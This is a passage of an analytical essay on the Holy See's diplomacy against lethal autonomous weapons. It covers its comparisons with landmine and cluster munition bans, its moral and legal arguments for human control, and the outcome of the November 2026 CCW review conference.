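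The ICRC replies on more empirical grounds that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to distrust promises of clean warfare, but it does not isolate the effect of autonomy. The claim that autonomous weapons would cause harm comparable to that of previously banned weapons remains the least proven part of the historical argument.

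A ban's scope is also hard to define. Engineers can add autonomy to many weapons, and the same drone may fly under a pilot's control in the morning and attack by itself in the afternoon. The mission recognised this early, writing in 2015 that its proposed prohibition covered the combination of lethal force with a possible loss of effective human control, not autonomy as such.

Under the 2016 paper's test, human control of an armed robot is significant if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the user knows everything the robot might do, and the place where it operates is "perfectly circumscribed and known". Few battlefields meet the last condition, so a strict reading would prohibit many weapons, perhaps including defensive ones that states already rely on.

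Negotiators can narrow the ban by defining it according to what a weapon targets. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricting other autonomous weapons. The Holy See took a similar position in November 2026, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), although its proposed ban would also cover systems that might cause accidental casualties. A rule about human targets would still allow systems that shoot down missiles. It is clearer than a rule about autonomy in general, but inspectors would still struggle to establish afterwards whether a person had chosen the target.

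### Whether there is still time

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet and were "years, not decades, away". Crootof, who defined autonomous weapons differently, wrote in the same month that they were already in use. The Holy See, like Human Rights Watch, treated the weapons as still to come. In 2016 and 2018 Jurkovič asked states to prevent them from becoming "the reality of tomorrow's warfare".

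The Holy See no longer describes autonomous weapons as a future danger. In 2014 Tomasi urged states to act before such weapons "fundamentally alter warfare". A Holy See paper dated 19 November 2026 said they had already "profoundly altered the nature of warfare", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). InfoVaticana reports that drones and systems with artificial intelligence are now widespread in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. People still steer many of those drones or approve their targets, so their spread does not show how often a machine alone decides to kill someone, but it is no longer possible to present the whole class of weapons as a future danger.

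This weakens the comparison with blinding lasers, which no army had fielded. States can still be urged to act before the weapons spread further, and the ICRC warns that once armies have deployed them widely, the risks "will be far harder to contain". In this respect, autonomous weapons are closer to landmines in the 1990s. Armies everywhere had mines, and most governments gave them up anyway, although the strongest military powers did not. Crootof lists existing military use as an obstacle to a ban, and the landmine case suggests that this obstacle is serious but does not rule out a ban.

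### The comparison with a mine

The Holy See draws a second analogy with landmines, based on how the weapons work. In a speech on 24 October 2025, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, then its permanent observer in New York, criticised withdrawals from the landmine treaty because anyone can set off a mine by accident. He said the "same concern" applies to all weapons that operate "without meaningful human control and oversight".

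Human Rights Watch has made the same comparison in more detail. Docherty's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the comparison back to a 1907 treaty on sea mines, which allowed certain mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. It also points out that the Ottawa Convention bans mines that the victim sets off but not those a soldier detonates by command.

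The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. A soldier chooses where to bury a mine and then leaves. Someone may step on it months later, without anyone having decided that this person should die.

The landmine convention does not ban an explosive that a soldier sets off by wire after seeing who is coming, even though it would cause the same wounds as a mine set off by its victim. The soldier's decision makes the legal difference, or at least a large part of it. There is also a practical reason, since a mine that needs an operator is much less likely to kill a farmer ten years after the war.

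A drone that picks its own human target is partly like a landmine. Its operator sends it to an area with a description of what to attack, and its software finds a match and fires. As with a mine, nobody has decided to kill that particular person. But a supporter could fairly describe the drone as a mine with a much better trigger, because its software is meant to tell a soldier from a child, which a mine cannot do, and its flight ends within hours.

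The analogy between mines and autonomous weapons is strong on human control but weaker on indiscriminate harm, the reason Caccia gave for rejecting mines. If a drone could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, his concern about civilians would largely disappear, and the Holy See would have to argue that a machine should not choose to kill even a soldier.

The earlier treaties do not settle that question. The Ottawa Convention leaves out anti-vehicle mines, which also explode without a human decision. The exemption in the cluster munitions ban counts a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. Both exceptions fit a ban on machines that target people better than a ban on all autonomous attacks.

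### Reasons that need no precedent

Most of the mission's 2015 and 2016 papers do not depend on history. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the expected military gain of an attack against the expected harm to civilians, and one of the mission's main arguments was that no one can reduce this judgement to numbers. It drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who used "prudence" to mean the ability to apply general knowledge to particular cases. A prudent judge sometimes departs from the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a machine to break its own rules.

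Technical progress could weaken this argument. Many current systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The mission foresaw machines that reprogram themselves and answered that they would still be following rules, but that does not settle how well they would judge. Technical progress would do less to weaken the objection in Tomasi's 2014 speech. He said that even a machine that technically complied with the law of war would be unacceptable, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision to kill.

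The mission also feared that responsibility would disappear. If a robot kills civilians, the commander can blame a software bug, a design fault or a broken communications link, and knowing this may make commanders less careful. Yet the 2015 paper quotes a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. If the maxim applies to machines, the commander is still responsible, and the difficulty is proving fault. Stricter liability rules could make that easier, so this argument supports regulation as much as a ban.

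The argument from dehumanisation is harder to answer with better engineering or law. The mission cited the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face awakens the moral conscience. A soldier who sees an enemy may feel pity and hold fire, while a machine has no such experience. One could object that a gunner firing at a target thirty kilometres away does not see a face either. The mission's argument holds only if the moral requirement is that a person decides to kill and can answer for that decision, whether or not they see the victim.

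Diego Mauri tries to give this moral claim legal force in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He is a legal scholar who took part in the Holy See's delegation to the Geneva talks, so he writes as a sympathetic insider. He admits that compassion alone is not enough, because the law does not oblige even a human soldier to spare a legitimate target. He turns to the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty on the laws of war and is also in the CCW's preamble. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants. The Holy See alluded to the clause in Geneva in April 2018 and mentioned it by name that August.

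Mauri argues that humanity, as people understand it today, requires a human to decide on each use of lethal force against a person. He concludes that the clause already prohibits machines from killing people on their own, and that a treaty would make this prohibition clearer and more effective. He accepts that the argument does not readily extend to attacks on objects.

Mauri also reports the main objections. The clause has never been enough on its own to make a weapon illegal, and most states that cite it in this debate treat it as a reason to write new law. A principle whose meaning changes with the times may also be open to arbitrary use. Mauri thinks a serious debate among states could overcome these problems, but his view remains a proposal about the law until more governments share it.

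The clause has a better record as an argument for a treaty. In June 1995, according to Human Rights Watch, the European Parliament used the clause's language to condemn deliberate blinding, four months before the CCW's parties agreed on Protocol IV.

The Holy See's moral objection to machines that kill people depends little on the historical argument, because it rests on what a decision to kill requires. The case for acting immediately depends more on history, since a government could accept the moral concern and still prefer to wait for evidence of harm, or refuse to spend years on a treaty it thought unattainable. The Holy See can best answer such a government by pointing to the people whom landmines and cluster munitions killed before the bans, and to the one weapon that the CCW stopped in time.

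## How far the earlier strategy carried over to autonomous weapons

The Holy See joined talks on cluster munitions outside the CCW eight months after asking for a moratorium, but on autonomous weapons it has worked within the CCW for thirteen years. It has asked for a moratorium and a treaty there, but has not joined its earlier partners in proposing a negotiating mandate.

### The first statements

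Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who had led the Geneva mission through the cluster munitions talks, also gave its first statement on autonomous weapons. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) told the CCW's annual meeting on 14 November that automated systems cannot make moral judgements about life and death. He supported a mandate "to start thinking about" the subject, then spent most of the speech on remotely piloted drones. He asked who is accountable for a violation when the pilot is thousands of miles away, and whether low risk to one side makes war more attractive. He did not ask for a ban or a moratorium, or mention landmines or cluster munitions.

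The Holy See's position was firmer by the CCW's first expert meeting in May 2014, where Tomasi warned of a "dehumanization of warfare", as Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) reported. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, listed the Holy See, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan as the five states there that wanted a ban. None of the other four had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions, and Egypt and Pakistan had joined neither of the earlier bans.

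The Holy See's partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns came to support a ban on autonomous weapons later than it did. By October 2019, 30 states wanted a prohibition, according to a list that Mauri reproduces. The list included Austria, Mexico and Peru, but not Ireland, New Zealand or Norway.

### The moratorium request

By December 2021, the Holy See was asking for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. That month Msgr. John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, told the CCW's review conference he was disappointed that its experts had made minimal progress. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) describes him as "reiterating" the call for negotiations and for a moratorium in the meantime, so the request was probably older.

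The Holy See also submitted a working paper to that conference, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, on turning ethical concerns into a "normative and operational framework". Putzer asked for human supervision that was adequate, meaningful and consistent. He used "consistent" to mean that a weapon must never be able to contradict the purpose its human commanders had set. A system that revised its own goals during a mission would not meet this requirement, even if it were highly accurate.

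The mission repeated the moratorium request in August 2024, as National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reported. In New York in September 2025, the Holy See (2025) asked for an "immediate moratorium" and a binding treaty. In February 2026 its representative, Msgr. Pacho, took the request to the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum that works by consensus (Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026)). The request appeared again in a working paper of 19 November 2026, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10.

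In 2006 Tomasi asked armies to stop using a weapon they already owned. The newer request on autonomous weapons covers development as well as use, which suits a technology that is still changing but makes compliance harder to check. Journalists and aid workers can find the remains of a cluster bomb, but they cannot see whether a laboratory is writing targeting software. The leading military powers have not slowed down either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

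### What the 2026 paper would prohibit

InfoVaticana describes a proposal for states to observe a moratorium while they negotiate a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover systems that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

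Under the Holy See's wording, a drone that searches for soldiers would clearly be illegal, but the part on accidental casualties is harder to apply. The law of war tolerates some accidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military gain. The Holy See's wording, read literally, would forbid an autonomous attack wherever any such deaths were foreseeable. A system that shoots down missiles would remain legal over the open sea but might not over a city, because wreckage falls on people, even though the missile would probably have killed more of them. Tank crews are another difficult case, because a weapon that searches for tanks is not searching for people, yet nobody would call the crew's deaths accidental.

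The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons that meet technical criteria, such as a limit on the number of submunitions. The exemption covers Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles. An inspector can verify most of the criteria by examining the shell. But under the Holy See's proposal, the same shell could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town.

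Technical criteria have their own weakness. At the Lima conference in 2007, the Holy See objected that low failure rates were not achieved in battle. A test based on expected casualties addresses the harm directly, but the army that wants to use the weapon would make the estimate and has an interest in keeping it low. Negotiators could combine the two approaches, for example by limiting the area and duration of an autonomous attack.

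### Campaigners, the Red Cross and partner states

Many of the Holy See's allies on autonomous weapons are the same as in its landmine and cluster munition diplomacy. Jody Williams, who coordinated the landmine campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Mary Wareham, its first coordinator, had also worked on the landmine and cluster munition bans. Beatrice Fihn, who reported on the failed CCW mandate in 2006, now heads a legal advocacy group and was commenting on the Geneva talks again in November 2026.

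The Holy See has praised this cooperation. In a 2018 speech reported by Catholic Online, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič welcomed the growing participation of "States, civil society and the scientific community" in the debate. Tomasi had credited states and campaigners in similar terms for the Ottawa Convention. Jurkovič added scientists, who matter more for autonomous weapons than for landmines because delegates need to know what the software can do.

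The Red Cross also remains close to the Holy See. Before the November 2026 conference, it asked for binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo XIV supported the call, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

The Holy See has worked less closely with other governments on autonomous weapons than it did on cluster munitions. Before the 2026 conference, seven states proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Four of them had sponsored the 2006 mandate proposal with the Holy See, which did not sponsor the new proposal.

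A joint paper from the previous year shows the same gap. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it on behalf of 44 states, including all six of the Holy See's partners in the core group but not the Holy See itself. The Holy See may have agreed with the paper, since it asks for at least as much in its own papers, and it may have preferred to make its ethical case separately. But it has mostly spoken on its own behalf about autonomous weapons, whereas in 2006 it helped to organise a coalition.

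### An AI organisation and an encyclical

In 2021 Putzer also proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence, which would help all states take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful uses. The Holy See revived the idea in its 2026 paper, but InfoVaticana says the organisation would supervise the development of autonomous weapons.

The landmine and cluster munition treaties created no such body. Putzer's wording closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises members access to civilian nuclear technology, so the proposal was probably modeled on nuclear arms control. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept limits and inspections in return for help with peaceful uses. AI would be harder to supervise than uranium, because anyone can copy software and the same program may serve civilian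 and military purposes.

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, gave the campaign a stronger basis in Church teaching. Encyclicals are formal letters and among the most authoritative papal documents. Leo wrote that people must not hand over lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes". Human Rights Watch welcomed the encyclical in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) as building on the Church's existing position. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) highlights the encyclical's demands for a clear chain of human responsibility and a shared international framework to curb the arms race.

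The Holy See's November paper repeats the encyclical's requirement of "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". According to PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), the paper also warns that people may rely so heavily on automated assessments that they stop judging for themselves, even when they are formally in charge. If so, an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is not really in control. The concern therefore also applies to software that recommends targets to human operators, not only to autonomous weapons.

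The same paper explains that by "disarming" technology Leo means holding back some technical capabilities, or placing them under common limits, when they threaten human dignity or peace. It does not dispute a state's right to armed defence. This helps in Geneva, where a broader argument against war would lose most of the governments the Holy See needs to persuade.

Governments can ignore an encyclical, but the Holy See's diplomats cannot easily give up a principle that the pope has just stated in one. They can compromise more easily on the treaty's definitions, its timetable and the rules for weapons aimed at objects.

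Leo also publicly urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in October 2026, shortly before the talks, according to *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026). Benedict XVI had similarly called for a ban on cluster munitions on the eve of the Dublin negotiations, which had no consensus rule and produced a treaty within two weeks.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with 128 parties. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

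Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban, according to a press report cited in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Government experts will "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war and report back in 2028. The parties did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

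The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward because the parties had agreed to begin drafting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted the result. Both views are fair. The new mandate goes further than the CCW's 2006 decision, which was only to hold an expert meeting on how existing law applied, but it also allows a government that opposes a treaty to spend two years working towards guidelines instead.

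Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, reports that the Holy See had asked for a binding agreement and for political will "before it is too late". It had submitted that appeal two days before the compromise, which included neither the moratorium nor the commitment to binding law that it had requested.

### Leaving the CCW or staying

The case for leaving the CCW is much the same as in 2006, since a large majority wants a treaty and a few states can block it. The CCW has also become less able to hold a debate. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The Oslo process, which took place outside the CCW, went from its first conference to a finished text in fifteen months. Human Rights Watch has argued since 2022 for separate talks on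 autonomous weapons, with the landmine and cluster munition treaties among its models.

States could also negotiate through the UN General Assembly, as they did for the nuclear ban. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single government could prevent talks from starting.

The case for staying in the talks is stronger than it was for cluster munitions. The cluster munitions ban did some good without the largest armies because its members destroyed millions of submunitions. Autonomous weapons are mostly still in development, and the states leading that development are the ones that would stay out of a treaty, so a treaty among the others would destroy few stockpiles. It might stigmatise the weapons, but the record of the cluster munitions ban gives little reason to rely on that. The new mandate is another reason to wait, because a walkout now would let opponents blame the treaty's supporters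 for abandoning talks that had just begun.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some autonomous weapons. If she is right, each year of delay makes any later treaty harder to enforce, whichever countries sign it.

The Holy See is not known to have clearly endorsed separate talks. In November 2014 it told the CCW that autonomous weapons were "larger than the scope of the CCW" and needed scientific, cultural and economic discussion as well as legal work (Holy See, 2014). That could justify another forum, but the same speech asked the CCW's parties to decide on the necessary measures. In August 2024 the Holy See welcomed that April's Vienna conference on autonomous weapons as evidence of a growing public conscience, but did not present it as the start of a new negotiation.

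Its mission in New York has been equally cautious. In 2024 the Holy See welcomed the UN Secretary-General's recommendation of a binding treaty by 2026, and in May 2025 it "strongly" supported the recommendation again (Holy See (2025)). It did not say in either passage where states should negotiate the treaty. Pacho's February speech points towards staying, because he regretted that diplomacy based on force was replacing dialogue and the search for consensus (Middle East Council of Churches' *Holy See* (2026)).

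The Holy See could pursue a ban in the CCW and in separate talks at the same time, as it did on cluster munitions when it worked in both the CCW and the Oslo process. But it now lacks an invitation like Norway's. Neither ABC News nor NPR mentions any government offering to host separate talks after the November conference.

### Inherited strategy or common practice

The Holy See connects autonomous weapons with earlier bans, but mostly to argue for action. Jurkovič asked the CCW to prohibit them as it had prohibited other weapons, and Archbishop Gabriele Caccia compared them with mines. Neither said that the Holy See was following the plan it had used on cluster munitions, so the similarities in strategy are inferred from its conduct.

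| Element | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to earlier bans | Ottawa Convention, cited in 2006 | Several weapons bans, cited in 2016 and 2018 | Stated by the Holy See |
| Moratorium until a treaty exists | Use only, 2006 | Development and use, by 2021 | Inferred |
| Papal appeal before major talks | Benedict XVI, 2008 | Leo XIV, 2026 | Inferred |
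| Joint proposal for a mandate | Co-sponsor, 2006 | Not among the seven sponsors, 2026 | No continuity |
| Talks outside the CCW | Core group member, 2007–08 | No clear endorsement | No continuity so far |

Some of these similarities may exist simply because the Holy See used methods common among campaigners, the Red Cross and sympathetic governments. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked governments for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in April 2013, seven months before Tomasi's first statement. The 2026 deadline came from the UN Secretary-General. Mauri notes that many advocacy groups and some states also invoke the Martens clause.

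The order of events supports this explanation. Tomasi had made the appeal for a moratorium on cluster munitions seven years earlier, so if the Geneva mission had been working from that plan in 2013, he was the person most likely to say so. Yet he asked only for discussion of autonomous weapons. The documented requests for a moratorium on them came after he left, when campaigners and UN officials had been making similar demands for years.

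But the mission had itself requested moratoria on mines in 2005 and on cluster munitions in 2006, well before Heyns wrote his report. It had also helped to develop the methods that campaigners later used on autonomous weapons, and that experience probably made them easy to adopt. Shared practice explains the timing and much of the wording better than a deliberate plan does.
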